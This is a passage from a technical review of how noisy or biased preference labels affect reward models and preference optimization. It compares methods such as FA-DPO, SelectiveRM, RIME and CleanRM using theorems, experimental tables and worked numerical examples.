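Xu and colleagues' flipping-aware DPO (FA-DPO) can contradict the majority. It builds their pair-by-pair flip rate ε into the training loss. If the language model gives the recorded choice a probability of p before any flipping, the recorded label has a probability of (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p), and training maximizes the probability of the recorded labels. The logistic regression predicts ε from length, how improbable the texts are under the language model, and the gap between their rewards. Training alternates between the language model and this regression. As the estimate of ε rises towards one half, the label loses its influence, and above one half the model learns from the reversed label.

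In the experiment described earlier, the researchers reversed every label whose features passed a threshold. The next table compares accuracy on clean test pairs for a model with one billion parameters.

| Method | HH_Golden, 20% reversed | HH_Golden, 40% reversed | UltraFeedback, 20% reversed | UltraFeedback, 40% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 83.5% | 58.6% | 58.6% | 51.9% |
| Robust DPO | 87.8% | 56.8% | 61.7% | 47.7% |
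| FA-DPO | 98.1% | 98.8% | 69.8% | 70.8% |

Robust DPO assumes a constant flip rate, which was wrong here, and it did worse than plain DPO at a 40% flip rate. FA-DPO lost almost no performance. Its assumption didn't match the simulated flips exactly, because its regression used only length features in these tests, while the flips could also depend on the other features. But the test still favoured FA-DPO, because both the flips and its estimate of them came from logistic models of similar features.

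FA-DPO can't identify the wrong labels from the likelihood, because replacing p with 1 − p and ε with 1 − ε leaves the probability of the recorded label unchanged. For instance, p = 0.9 with ε = 0.2 gives 0.74, and so does p = 0.1 with ε = 0.8. Annotators usually record the better response in the first case and the worse one in the second.

The paper's theorems do not resolve this ambiguity, because each assumes the other's conclusion. Theorem 4.3 states that training recovers the clean preferences if the flip probabilities are given, and Theorem 4.5 states that training finds the flip probabilities if the clean preferences are already correct.

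In practice, FA-DPO's results depend on where training starts. Its warm-up stage fits the flip probabilities using what the language model learns early in training. With 20% of HH_Golden labels reversed, accuracy was 97–99% with the warm-up and 77–85% without it, depending on the training schedule. Plain DPO reached 83.5%.

Suppose the reversed labels were correct because users really wanted the other response whenever the features passed the threshold. FA-DPO would have learned the same model from the same training labels. At a 40% reversal rate, a model that matches 98.8% of the original labels would then be wrong on about 40% of pairs. A developer may have good reason to think that the pattern came from annotators rather than users' wishes, but that reason has to come from outside the labels.

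A bias towards longer responses would be harder for FA-DPO than these simulated flips, because its length features ignore which response is longer.

### Discarding labels that disagree with their neighbours

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* proposes SelectiveRM, which discards suspicious labels. Unlike the other methods, it trains on labels for single responses. It starts from optimal transport, a way of matching two collections so that the total difference between matched items is as small as possible. Here the collections are the training texts with their recorded labels and the same texts with the model's predictions. The difference between two items is larger if their texts differ in meaning or if the label and the prediction disagree.

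SelectiveRM matches only a set fraction of the labels, whereas a full match would have to include them all. It leaves out the worst fits, which are usually labels that contradict the predictions for similar texts. The model then trains on the remaining matches, and the process repeats.

SelectiveRM assumes that correct labels agree with their neighbours more often than wrong ones do. This is reasonable when mistakes are scattered, but the paper acknowledges that it may fail when errors are systematic. For example, if 70 of 100 similar responses have the same wrong label, a filter that keeps 70% of labels would tend to discard the 30 correct ones. If two worlds had identical labels, SelectiveRM would discard the same ones in each, even if different labels were correct.

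The paper's theorem bounds clean error only on the examples the method keeps, and the bound includes a penalty proportional to their average flip rate. The paper argues that filtering makes this penalty small, but that is true only if most of the labels the filter removes are wrong.

The researchers flipped training labels in three datasets and measured errors on unaltered test labels. Compared with plain training, SelectiveRM reduced the mean squared error from 0.083 to 0.063 on HelpSteer, from 0.120 to 0.107 on UltraFeedback, and from 0.089 to 0.057 on PKU-SafeRLHF. The strongest competing method achieved most of the same gain, with errors of 0.066, 0.108 and 0.062. The best fraction of training data to keep was roughly one minus the flip rate, so a developer needs some idea of that rate.

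The method also used information beyond the noisy labels. It identified similar texts using the internal representations of an existing reward model, which may already separate good responses from bad ones.

Squared error is a poor test of whether a model orders responses correctly. If the true labels are certain but each training label has a 30% chance of being flipped, a model that learns the noisy probabilities perfectly will predict 0.7 for good responses and 0.3 for bad ones. Its squared error against the true labels is 0.09, although it never ranks a bad response above a good one.

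The PKU-SafeRLHF results partly fit this pattern. Plain training had an average absolute error of 0.273. If every error had been that size, the squared error would have been 0.075, not far below the actual 0.089. Most errors were thus moderate, as they would be if the noise had pulled predictions towards the middle. SelectiveRM's lower squared error may therefore come largely from more confident predictions.

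### Must plain training learn the noise?

The case for SelectiveRM rests on a stronger claim, that plain training "inherently compels the model to memorize noise". Its Theorem 2.1 divides the average training loss at input x into two parts:

(1 − ρ(x)) × loss on the correct label + ρ(x) × loss on the wrong label.

Wrong labels change the model's choice only when the flip rate ρ(x) exceeds one half, because training minimises the combined loss on correct and wrong labels. If one label is certainly correct and ρ(x) = 0.4, the log-loss is lowest when the model gives that label a probability of 0.6, so the model is less confident but still chooses correctly. This contradicts the paper's conclusion that wrong labels dominate training wherever ρ(x) is high and that the model then has to fit them. When ρ(x) does exceed one half, every method that follows the majority makes the same mistake.

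This argument assumes unlimited data and a model that can fit each input separately. Even with unlimited data, minimising log-loss can rank the three answers in the earlier example in the wrong order, although no flip rate there exceeds 45%. This error occurs because the model gives each response a single reward, not because it memorises labels.

Most preference pairs have only one label, and a large network trained for many passes over a finite dataset can memorise every label, including the wrong ones. If the flip rate is 40% and the network copies the label of the most similar training pair, it will be wrong on 40% of new pairs. If it takes the majority label of 101 similar pairs, it will be wrong on only about 2%. Noise-aware training can therefore help at flip rates below one half, because it makes the model rely less on individual labels. The handwritten-digit experiment, which made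 100 passes over 10,000 pairs, may be an example of this.

### When robust training does worse

A method that assumes the wrong kind of noise can do more harm than ignoring noise. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) tested this on simulated robots in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*. A robot learned its reward from comparisons between pairs of short movement sequences, then learned to move to maximise that reward. A program labelled each pair by the true reward, and the researchers flipped 10–40% of the labels.

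The experiments used several patterns of noise. In one, labels were more likely to flip when two sequences were similar. In another, flips depended on the forces at the robot's joints. A third reversed the labels on the pairs that the reward model was least able to separate, and a hybrid combined this pattern with one of the others.

The main robust method was RIME, which detects and filters out wrong labels and works well against uniform noise. Its performance fell sharply under some of the new noise patterns, and in most settings, methods with no explicit protection against noise did better. The effect of the noise depended on both its pattern and the robot. For example, on a walking task, RIME performed better with noise based on joint forces than with uniform flips.

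Filtering can fail under the third pattern. RIME treats labels with a low training loss as more trustworthy. But when the reward model gives two sequences almost equal rewards, either label has a log-loss of about 0.69, so the loss is little help in identifying wrong labels. A filter may then remove useful labels elsewhere while keeping many of the reversed ones.

The teachers and robots were simulated, so the results may not carry over directly to people judging text. But Li and colleagues also used language models as teachers, and the models' errors resembled the feature-dependent patterns more than uniform noise. Developers who train reward models on labels from language models may therefore face the kind of noise that RIME handled badly.

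## Do the theorems describe neural reward models as they are trained?

Most of the theorems so far describe a learner that chooses a model from a fixed class by counting errors and has enough labels to find the best one. Developers instead train a network with billions of parameters to minimise log-loss, usually on one label per pair, and stop after a few passes over the data. They also use the reward values to train a language model, but the theorems cover only which of two rewards is higher.

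### When log-loss finds the right order

If a share η̃ of annotators favours A over B, the average log-loss on that pair is lowest when A's reward exceeds B's by log(η̃/(1 − η̃)). This gap is positive exactly when η̃ exceeds one half, so log-loss is classification-calibrated. The guarantee that Menon and colleagues prove for symmetric noise therefore extends to log-loss if the model class is rich enough.

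A reward model can have close to the lowest possible log-loss and still rank responses in the wrong order. For any model, the noisy excess risk is at most √(2 × excess log-loss), where excess log-loss is the model's average log-loss minus the lowest possible average. Suppose one response is certainly better in every pair and annotators pick it 55% of the time. The lowest possible log-loss is then 0.688. A model that leans very slightly towards the worse response in every pair has a log-loss of about 0.693, only 0.005 higher, but its noisy excess risk is 10 percentage points and it gets every clean label wrong.

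When the class of reward functions is restricted, minimising log-loss can fail even under the mildest noise. Menon and colleagues cite Long and Servedio's 2008 result that minimising a convex loss over linear scores can do no better than random guessing under symmetric label noise. The example below adapts their construction to a reward that is a weighted sum of two features. The last column gives the reward gap that minimises log-loss when 20% of labels flip at random.

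| Share of pairs | Better response's lead on feature 1 | Better response's lead on feature 2 | Learned gap in its favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1 | 0 | 1.64 |
| 25% | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.73 |
| 50% | 0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

A reward that used only feature 1 would order every pair correctly. Without flips, log-loss training would too, because it could keep raising the weights. With flips, a large reward gap on the first group adds a large loss whenever a label contradicts it, which holds the weight on feature 1 down to 1.64. Training then raises the weight on feature 2 to 2.60 to widen the gap on the second group, and this reverses the third group. The model misorders half of all pairs, even with unlimited data. Minimizing the number of disagreements with the labels, instead of log loss, would avoid these errors because the flip rate is constant.

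Training only a final linear layer on a language model's frozen features uses a restricted class of this kind, although with thousands of features instead of two. Training every layer makes the class much richer.

### One reward per response

As noted earlier, a model that assigns each response a single reward cannot represent cyclic majorities, however large the network is. This limit can help or hurt. For an example where it helps, suppose answer 1 is certainly better than answer 2, which is certainly better than answer 3. If 60% of annotators prefer 1 to 2, 60% prefer 2 to 3 and 55% prefer 3 to 1, no set of rewards matches all three majorities. The best-fitting rewards match the first two and miss the third, which is the narrowest and the only wrong one, so the model learns the correct order.

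If instead 55% prefer 1 to 2, 60% prefer 2 to 3 and 60% prefer 3 to 1, the narrowest majority, which prefers 1 to 2, is correct. The best fit ranks answer 2 first, then 3, then 1, and is wrong on two of the three pairs. A model that could follow every majority would be wrong on only one. The error of a scalar reward model can therefore be above or below the clean-error floor calculated for a fully flexible model.

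### Do large networks memorise the wrong labels?

A network that can fit any set of labels can also fit the wrong ones. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge in *Label Noise* that simply training a deep network on noisy labels often works much worse than specialised methods. They propose learning the features without labels, then fitting a simple classifier to the noisy labels as if they were correct.

They tested this on the CIFAR-10N images described earlier and on CIFAR-100N, a similar set with more categories. Their classifier was ordinary logistic regression on DINOv2 features. The table compares its accuracy on clean test labels with that of the best of four noise-robust methods from the public leaderboard.

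| Training labels | Logistic regression on DINOv2 features | Best of the four robust methods |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N, majority of three annotators | 98.69% | 97.65% |
| CIFAR-10N, one annotator (three sets) | 98.65–98.80% | 97.39–97.55% |
| CIFAR-10N, "Worst" (40% wrong) | 95.71% | 96.34% |
| CIFAR-100N | 83.17% | 73.79% |

The simple method performed best on every label set except the noisiest version of CIFAR-10N. Its lead could come from DINOv2, which was trained on far more images, rather than from ignoring the noise.

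Another of their comparisons is more informative about memorisation. When they trained every layer of a ResNet-50, a standard image network, on the noisy labels, its accuracy fell as the noise increased. They also trained a ResNet-50 on only the CIFAR-10 images, without labels, and fitted a linear classifier to its features. That classifier's accuracy hardly changed with noise, so the robustness does not depend on extra images. A linear classifier on raw pixels was also robust, but much less accurate.

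Training every layer does not always lead to memorisation. Zhu and colleagues also trained a small four-layer network on handwritten digits for ten passes. In one run its accuracy was 98.97% with clean labels and 97.88% with half of them wrong. (As with CIFAR-10N, having ten possible answers makes this easier than a preference dataset with half its labels wrong.)

A typical reward model falls between the two methods. It starts from features that the language model learned without preference labels, but training then changes all the layers. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, provide some evidence on how much such a model memorises. They trained reward models with eight billion parameters on HelpSteer2, in which people rate how much better one response is than another, on a seven-level scale from −3 to +3. Minimising their loss fits both the rewards and the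 boundaries between the levels.

After five passes over 8,677 comparisons, one model predicted the exact human rating for 60.2% of its training pairs but only 29.7% of test pairs. This gap suggests that the model had learned many individual ratings as well as general patterns. But when the researchers replaced every training label with a random one, accuracy on those labels barely improved. The model apparently does not memorise arbitrary labels within five passes, although longer training or a higher learning rate might change that.

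### What theory exists for preference training

Luo and colleagues prove a guarantee for reward models that are deep networks. Their result on near-ties, described earlier, bounds regret in terms of the squared error in the rewards. The full theorem adds a bound on the squared error itself. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret with N comparisons is at most

N^(−β/((d + 2β)(3 − 2α))),

where d is the number of inputs to the reward function, β measures how smooth the function is, and a larger α means fewer near-ties.

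The guarantee improves very slowly with more data. With d = 10 and β = 2, halving the bound takes about two million times as many comparisons without the assumption about near-ties. With the assumption, it takes about 16,000 times as many when α = ½, and 128 times as many as α approaches one. Language models represent text with thousands of numbers, so d is much larger in practice. For d = 4,096, β = 1 and a million comparisons, the network specified in the theorem would have more than a million layers, each about 7.7 billion units wide.

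The theorem also assumes that annotators compare a fixed set of responses many times across prompts. Most preference data for language models does not have this structure. The theorem does show that a deep network can in principle learn the correct rewards from comparisons, provided that the labels follow those rewards.

Luo and colleagues used ten inputs and much smaller networks in their experiments. They varied the width from 4 to 4,096 units and the depth from 3 to 13 layers, training on 16,384 comparisons. Regret fell as the networks grew, then rose once they were too large for the data. A broad range of sizes came close to the minimum regret, so the exact architecture mattered less than the theorem might suggest.

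*How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) analyzes DPO and two related methods, but only during the early steps of training, while the loss is still within a constant factor of its starting value. (This Im is not the co-author of Im and Grigas.)

In their model, each prompt is a point on a sphere in d dimensions. The points form two clusters. One answer is correct for every prompt in the first cluster, and the other answer is correct for every prompt in the second. The parameter γ measures how tightly the points cluster, and each label flips with probability ε. Theorem 3.3 states that if the clusters are far enough apart, the error rate on clean labels is, with high probability, at most a constant times

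exp(−dγ²/(5(2 + γ))),

as long as ε is below one half by a margin that shrinks roughly like 1/√N. With d = 4,096 and ignoring the constant, the bound is about 0.2% for γ = 1/8 and about one in eight billion for γ = 1/4.

The bound can be this small at high flip rates because of how training begins. At first, every example has equal weight in the update, so the model moves along the difference between the average prompts of the two clusters. On average, random flips multiply that difference by 1 − 2ε, which shrinks it but does not change its direction. Stopping early also leaves the model little time to fit individual labels. The required number of examples grows at least as fast as 1/(γ²(1 − 2ε)²), so a flip rate of 0.4 requires nine times as many as a rate of 0.2.

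Im and Li tested the theory on Llama models, using statements that a person with a certain trait would or would not agree with. They flipped between 0% and 50% of the labels. Accuracy held up to higher flip rates on statements about willingness to make acausal trades than on statements about removing safety precautions. In the model's representation, the clusters of agree and disagree statements were farther apart for acausal trades. An instruction-tuned model with eight billion parameters separated the clusters best and was the most robust, while a model with three billion was the worst at both. A developer could therefore measure the separation before training to judge how much random noise the model will tolerate.

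These tasks are much simpler than ordinary reward modelling, because the model chooses between the same two short answers every time. Im and Li also remark that their theorem would still apply if each example had its own flip rate, with ε set to the average, but that can't be true if the flip rate depends on the content. If 60% of labels flip in the first cluster and none in the second, the average is 30%, but a flexible model with enough data would choose the wrong answer for every prompt in the first cluster, which is half of all prompts.

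### Reward models trained on random labels

Afsharrad and colleagues measured how random labels affect full-size reward models. They replaced a share of the HelpSteer2 training labels with ratings drawn uniformly from the seven levels. Many replacements still favour the original choice, because three of the levels favour each response and one is a tie. The second column is adjusted for this, assuming that the original label expressed a preference. The last two columns show accuracy on two public benchmarks for reward models.

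| Labels replaced | Labels that now favour the other response | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 11% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 21% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 32% | 72.2% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 43% | 53.2% | 45.2% |

With three quarters of the labels replaced, the model still did much better than chance. This fits the theory, since the remaining labels keep the original choice ahead (57% to 32%, with the rest ties). In principle the model could recover fully, but the signal on each pair is only a quarter as strong, so by the earlier square-root rule it would need about 16 times as many comparisons.

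Small differences in the table mean little. For example, on the reasoning part of RewardBench, the model trained entirely on random labels scored higher (66.8%) than the one with half its labels replaced (61.9%). Afsharrad and colleagues write that performance with 25% of labels replaced matches the clean baseline, which is true on RM-Bench but not clearly on RewardBench.

They also tested a second kind of noise, which moved ratings up or down by one level. This noise can turn a slight preference into a tie, or a tie into a slight preference, but it can never turn a preference for A into a preference for B. RewardBench accuracy was 84.6% even when they applied it to every label, but that is little evidence of robustness to wrong choices.

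*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* reports a larger test, mentioned earlier, with 33.6% of labels flipped. The researchers treated the scores of a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true rewards and trained much smaller reward models on its preferences for a single pass. They then used each small model to pick the best of up to 8,192 responses and recorded the highest true reward this achieved.

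In the paper's theory, true reward can rise by at most σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}), where σ is the spread of true rewards, K is the limit on how far the final policy may move from the original language model, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. If data is the limiting factor and p = 1, doubling M from 300,000 to 600,000 raises this bound by less than 3%.

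For the smallest reward model, which had 0.6 billion parameters, a curve of the form a + b√(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the gains with noiseless labels and 95.1% with noisy ones. For a model with 1.7 billion parameters, the figures were 98.9% and 96.3%. These figures measure how well each curve fits, not how much the noise reduced the reward, since a noisy-label curve could fit perfectly and still lie well below the noiseless one.

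All of these experiments inject harmless noise, which weakens the majority for the better response without systematically reversing it. Luo and colleagues did the same when they set the choice probabilities for some pairs to random values between 40% and 60%. The experiments show that neural reward models can tolerate a good deal of such noise, as the theorems predict, but they can't measure the harm from biases that annotators share. Any such bias in HelpSteer2 was already present in the "0%" row of the table. When Xu and colleagues reversed labels according to the content of the responses, the model lost accuracy roughly in proportion.

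### The right order with the wrong sizes

Randomly flipped labels can leave every pair in the right order and still distort the learned rewards. Suppose clean labels follow the Bradley–Terry model with a true reward gap of 4, so the better response wins 98.2% of clean comparisons. If 5% of labels then flip, its win rate drops to 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.982 = 93.4%, and the reward gap that best fits this rate is log(0.934/0.066) = 2.65. If 20% flip, the win rate is 78.9% and the best-fitting gap is 1.32.

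| True gap | Learned gap, 5% flips | Learned gap, 20% flips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 1.68 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 2.65 | 1.32 |
| 8 | 2.94 | 1.39 |

Label flips shrink large reward gaps the most. Annotators who err 20% of the time will choose the better response in at most 80% of comparisons, however much better it is, so the learned gap never exceeds log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39.

This follows because the flip rate shifts every threshold except one half (Menon and colleagues, Proposition 5). A true gap above 2 corresponds to a learned gap above 1.68 when 5% of labels are flipped, and above 0.99 when 20% are. When flip rates differ between prompts, learned gaps can be in the wrong order. In the table, a true gap of 4 with 20% flips gives a smaller learned gap than a true gap of 2 with 5% flips.

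Squared error therefore has a separate minimum above zero. When labels are flipped at random, the learned gaps approach the values in the table instead of the true ones, however many labels the developer collects. Luo and colleagues' bound on regret depends on squared error, so it would stay above zero too, even though a model that orders every pair correctly has no regret.

With more than two responses to a prompt, the reward gaps can't all fit even the noisy labels. If three responses have true rewards spaced 4 units apart and 20% of labels flip, the gap that best fits each pair on its own is 1.32 for neighbours and 1.39 for the first and third responses. But the gap between the first and third has to be the sum of the other two, so minimising log loss gives gaps of 0.95, 0.95 and 1.89.

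Long training can instead make reward gaps too large. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that their losses have no minimum if the model places every training pair at the right level, because multiplying all the rewards and boundaries by a larger number always lowers the loss. To prevent this, they add a penalty on the size of the boundaries. The Bradley–Terry loss also has no minimum when a network fits every label.

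In the RewardBench comparison, a plain Bradley–Terry model ranked 433 pairs wrongly, with an average reward gap of 3.8 units and some gaps as large as 20. If the model matched the annotators' probabilities, a gap of 20 would mean that fewer than one annotator in 400 million disagreed with its ranking. The model trained with the penalty ranked 282 pairs wrongly, with an average gap of 0.5 units. Part of the drop in average gap may reflect a smaller reward scale, since the penalty also keeps rewards small. Dividing each error by the model's typical reward gap would give a fairer comparison.

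### What distorted rewards do to a policy

In reinforcement learning, the size of a reward determines how far the language model moves from the original model. With a penalty of strength λ for drifting, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to its original probability times exp(reward/λ). If two responses are equally likely at the start, their true reward gap is 4, and λ = 1, a model trained with the true rewards would choose the better response 98.2% of the time. With the learned rewards, it would do so 93.4% of the time if 5% of labels were flipped and 78.9% if 20% were. The annotators' labels favor the better response at these same rates, so the trained model reproduces their mistakes.

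A developer could at least partly offset a uniform flip rate by reducing λ. If the rates differ between prompts, no single λ is right for all of them. Setting λ = 0.33 would bring the noisier prompt back to 98.2%, but it would raise the cleaner one to 99.97%, so training would push the model too hard on the cleaner prompt.

The distortion can also lead to the wrong behaviour when a policy has to behave the same way across many prompts. Suppose adding caveats to an answer raises the true reward by 4 on medical questions and lowers it by 2 on coding questions, and the two kinds are equally common. Adding caveats everywhere then raises the average reward by 1. If 20% of labels flip on the medical questions and 5% on the coding questions, the learned effects are +1.32 and −1.68, which average to −0.18. Training would then discourage caveats, even though the reward model orders every pair correctly.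 A policy that could add caveats only to medical answers would avoid this mistake.

Best-of-N sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of N responses to a prompt, also avoids this problem because it uses only the order of the scores. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, measure a reward model's quality by its pairwise error, the probability that it misorders two responses drawn from the original language model (a tie in only one of the true and learned rewards counts as half an error). Multiplying all the model's rewards by ten leaves this error unchanged but can greatly increase the squared error, so a reward model can have zero pairwise error and an arbitrarily large squared error.

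They judge the chosen responses by win rate, the probability that a response beats a random one from the original model. If ε is the pairwise error, Theorem 3 states that best-of-N falls short of a comparison policy's win rate by at most a constant times

N·ε·log(1/ε) + (a term for good responses that N samples may miss).

The first term grows with N because a larger sample is more likely to include a response that the reward model overrates. Suppose 1% of responses are the worst of all, but the reward model scores them highest. The pairwise error is only about 2%, since few random pairs include such a response. But a sample of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one, and best-of-100 will then select one.

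The guarantee therefore requires a very low pairwise error. With ε = 0.05 and N = 16, the first term is 2.4 before the constant is applied, while a win rate cannot exceed one. If the error measured against clean labels could not fall below 5% on such pairs, the guarantee would be uninformative at that N, however many noisy labels the developer collected.

Sriraman and Block also analyse a variant that picks at random from the top N/M responses, where M is a fixed number. The first term is then M·ε, which does not grow with N. In the example, picking at random from the top 10 of 100 responses selects one of the worst about 10% of the time instead of 63%.

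Audrey Huang and co-workers had earlier found best-of-N suboptimal, but they assumed a small squared error and measured the average true reward. Sriraman and Block instead use pairwise error and win rate, and prove that best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. They argue that win rate is the more natural goal when people only compare responses. They also show that a small pairwise error does not guarantee a small loss in average true reward, because a slightly worse than average response and a seriously harmful one can have almost the same win rate but very different true rewards.

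## How much do repeated or clean labels change the answer?

Asking more annotators about the same pair gives a better estimate of the noisy posterior η̃, but it adds no information about the clean posterior η. By the earlier formula for three independent votes, taking the majority raises label accuracy from 80% to 89.6% on pairs where annotators are usually right, but lowers it from 30% to 21.6% on pairs where they are usually wrong.

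| Votes per pair | Annotators right 80% of the time | Right 55% of the time | Right 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 55% | 30% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 57.5% | 21.6% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 59.3% | 16.3% |
| 15 | 99.6% | 65.4% | 5.0% |

Voting also makes bad labels look more reliable. In the last column, two individual annotators agree 58% of the time, while two separate panels of three agree 66% of the time. Higher agreement after voting therefore doesn't show that the labels have become more accurate.

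Even on harmless pairs, a developer who pays by the vote would learn more from three new pairs with one vote each than from one pair with three votes. By the earlier square-root rule, the number of pairs a learner needs is inversely proportional to the square of the signal, 2p − 1, where p is the accuracy of the labels. At 80% accuracy, a majority of three raises the signal from 0.6 to 0.79, so one pair with three votes is worth about 1.7 pairs with one vote. Near a tie, it is worth at most 2.25.

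### Keep every vote, or only the majority?

Much of that loss comes from discarding how the votes split. *How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2026) compares training on every vote with training on majority votes. In its model, m people label each of n examples, and the right answer is determined by a score, which is a weighted sum of the example's features. Each labeller's probability of choosing A can depend on the score differently, but it is always one half at a score of zero and on the correct side of one half otherwise. Every labeller is therefore more likely to be right than wrong on any example with a nonzero score, which makes the clean-error floor zero by assumption. The results concern how fast each method approaches that floor.

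One method fits a logistic regression to all nm labels, and the other fits it to the n majority votes. If all labellers share the same logistic curve and the features follow a standard normal distribution, then for large m the variance of the learned boundary's direction shrinks in proportion to 1/m with all labels and 1/√m with majority votes. Quadrupling the number of labellers therefore cuts the variance to a quarter using all labels, but only to a half using majority votes.

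Majority votes are less informative because most of their outcomes are nearly certain in advance. With m voters, the result is in doubt only for examples whose score is within about 1/√m of zero, which make up roughly 1/√m of the data. For the rest, the majority label doesn't show whether the vote was 11–4 or 15–0. Cheng and colleagues prove that no method given only the majority votes can beat this rate.

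The gap between majority voting and keeping every label depends on how common near-ties are. If most examples are close to ties, majority voting does almost as well. If near-ties are very rare, adding voters eventually makes the majority-vote estimate worse, because a straight boundary then separates the majority labels almost perfectly and logistic regression is unstable on such data.

Majority voting also inflates the gaps between learned rewards. When 80% of annotators prefer a response, the reward gap that best fits their individual votes is 1.39. The best-fitting gap rises to 2.15 for majorities of three and about 5.5 for majorities of 15. In the model, the inflation grows in proportion to the square root of the number of voters. A developer who knows neither the number of voters nor the shape of their curves cannot correct for it, because different reward scales can produce identical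 majority votes.

Majority votes are more robust, however. If the labellers' curves differ or are not logistic, the variance from using every label stops falling as the number of votes per example, m, grows, because fitting the wrong curve leaves an error on each example that more votes cannot average out. The majority-vote variance keeps shrinking like 1/√m. Both variances still fall in proportion to 1/n as the number of examples, n, grows. Cheng and colleagues also show that a developer who first estimates the labellers' curves can regain the faster 1/m rate.

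In tests of these predictions on two real datasets and a large semi-synthetic one, models trained on majority votes gave poorly calibrated probabilities and made more classification errors than models trained on every label. How many more errors they made depended on the noise.

Reward models show a similar but less regular pattern. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) trained Bradley–Terry models either on the share of annotators who preferred each response or on the majority's choice. They trained a one-billion-parameter model on four datasets and an eight-billion-parameter model on two of those. On RewardBench, the models trained on shares had lower log-loss in five of the six comparisons and higher accuracy in four. The smaller model's results were erratic. One version trained on shares had an accuracy of 44.7%, which is below chance.

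### What a clean label adds

Clean labels can distinguish between the two worlds used in the lower bound. In the tax-form example with ρ = 0.4, the short answer suits 62.5% of users in one world and 37.5% in the other, so clean labels from about 40 randomly chosen users would identify the right world 95% of the time. If the question had a single correct answer, one verified label would be enough to identify it.

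Clean labels must come from a source that does not share the annotators' bias, such as checked answers or better-equipped annotators. A developer can use clean labels to audit or correct the noisy ones, or to train a reward model directly.

Training directly on clean labels avoids the floor that biased annotators create, but a few hundred labels are too few to fit a reward with thousands of features. Using the same labels to correct for the bias leaves fewer unknowns to estimate. Suppose annotators add a bonus for length to every response's reward, as in the earlier Bradley–Terry example, and the developer knows everything about this bias except its size. If clean labels follow the Bradley–Terry formula with the true rewards, 400 labels on pairs that differ by one unit of length are enough to estimate the bonus to within about ±0.2 units. Correction needs so few labels here because the developer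 knows the form of the bias, which is rarely so simple.

### Auditing the floor

To audit the floor, a developer draws pairs at random, finds which response most annotators prefer in each, obtains a gold label and counts the contradictions. If a share s of n gold labels contradicts the majority, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(s(1 − s)/n).

If 5% of majorities are wrong, about 20 of 400 gold labels should contradict the majority, and the estimated share of wrong majorities has a margin of error of ±2.1 percentage points. Reducing that margin to about ±1 point takes 1,600 labels. If none of the 400 contradict the majority, the developer can be 95% confident that the true share of wrong majorities is below about 0.75%.

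Finding the majority label can cost more than collecting the gold labels. Suppose annotators are right 80% of the time on 95% of pairs and 30% of the time on the rest, so the true majority is wrong on 5% of pairs. In an audit with three votes per pair, the majority vote would contradict the gold label on 13.8% of pairs, mostly because three votes can produce a wrong majority even when most annotators would choose correctly. Fifteen votes per pair would reduce this to 5.2%, but auditing 400 pairs would then take 6,000 votes.

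Comparing a trained reward model's choices with the gold labels doesn't require panels, but it measures all of the model's clean error, including mistakes that more noisy labels would fix. Gold labels can also vary on the same pair. If a response suits 90% of users, a model that correctly ranks it higher will still mismatch 10% of the gold labels. One gold label per pair therefore measures the error rate, which equals the excess risk only where the right answer is certain.

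A random sample can also miss errors concentrated in a rare kind of prompt. Suppose questions about inheritance tax make up 0.2% of the data and the majority is wrong on all of them. A random sample of 400 pairs has a 45% chance of containing no such question. These errors add only 0.2 points to the overall floor, but the reward model favours the wrong answer on every question about inheritance tax. To find such errors, a developer can sample each kind of prompt separately and weight the results by how common each kind is, though this works only for kinds the developer thought to list.

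### Building trusted labels into training

Several recent methods use trusted labels during training. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates flip rates from them, and *ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses them to correct labels from another model. Fang and colleagues use coarse quality labels to separate how good a response is from how much people disagree about it.

| Method | Number of trusted labels | Where the trusted labels came from | Where the other labels came from |
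|---|---|---|---|
| CleanRM | 5% of the training data, or at most about 1,850 for HelpSteer | Existing dataset scores, divided into good and bad (GPT-4 supplied those in UltraFeedback) | The same kind of scores, with simulated flips |
| ABC-Align (reward-model tests) | 1%, 5% or 10% of about 78,000 comparisons | Existing preferences, which the paper treats as human | Simulated flips, or other reward models in one test |
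| Anchor guidance | Two coarse labels on every response | A public reward model or a language-model judge | Split votes from people in three datasets and from reward models in a fourth |

None of these reward-model tests used a small set of independently verified human judgements, so they give only indirect evidence of what such a set would achieve.

CleanRM scores single responses, with a label of 1 for good and 0 for bad. In the first stage, a small network predicts two flip rates for each response, ρ₊ for good responses and ρ₋ for bad ones. The method then converts each recorded label into an estimate of the clean one:

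estimate = (recorded label − ρ₋) / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋).

With flip rates ρ₊ = 0.2 and ρ₋ = 0.1, a recorded label of 1 becomes an estimate of 1.29, and a recorded 0 becomes −0.14. If the rates are right, these estimates average to the clean posterior. CleanRM pairs them with clean labels on similar texts using optimal transport, the matching technique behind SelectiveRM, and adjusts the flip rates to minimize the total mismatch. In the second stage, it trains the reward model on the noisy labels with a loss that corrects for both rates.

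Pan and colleagues prove that the corrected loss equals the clean loss on average if the flip rates are correct and sum to less than one. Their correction can overturn a wrong majority, which a correction with one constant flip rate below one half cannot do. If annotators mark 70% of good responses as bad and 10% of bad ones as good, and 30% of them mark a response as good, the probability that its clean label is good is (0.3 − 0.1)/0.2 = 1.

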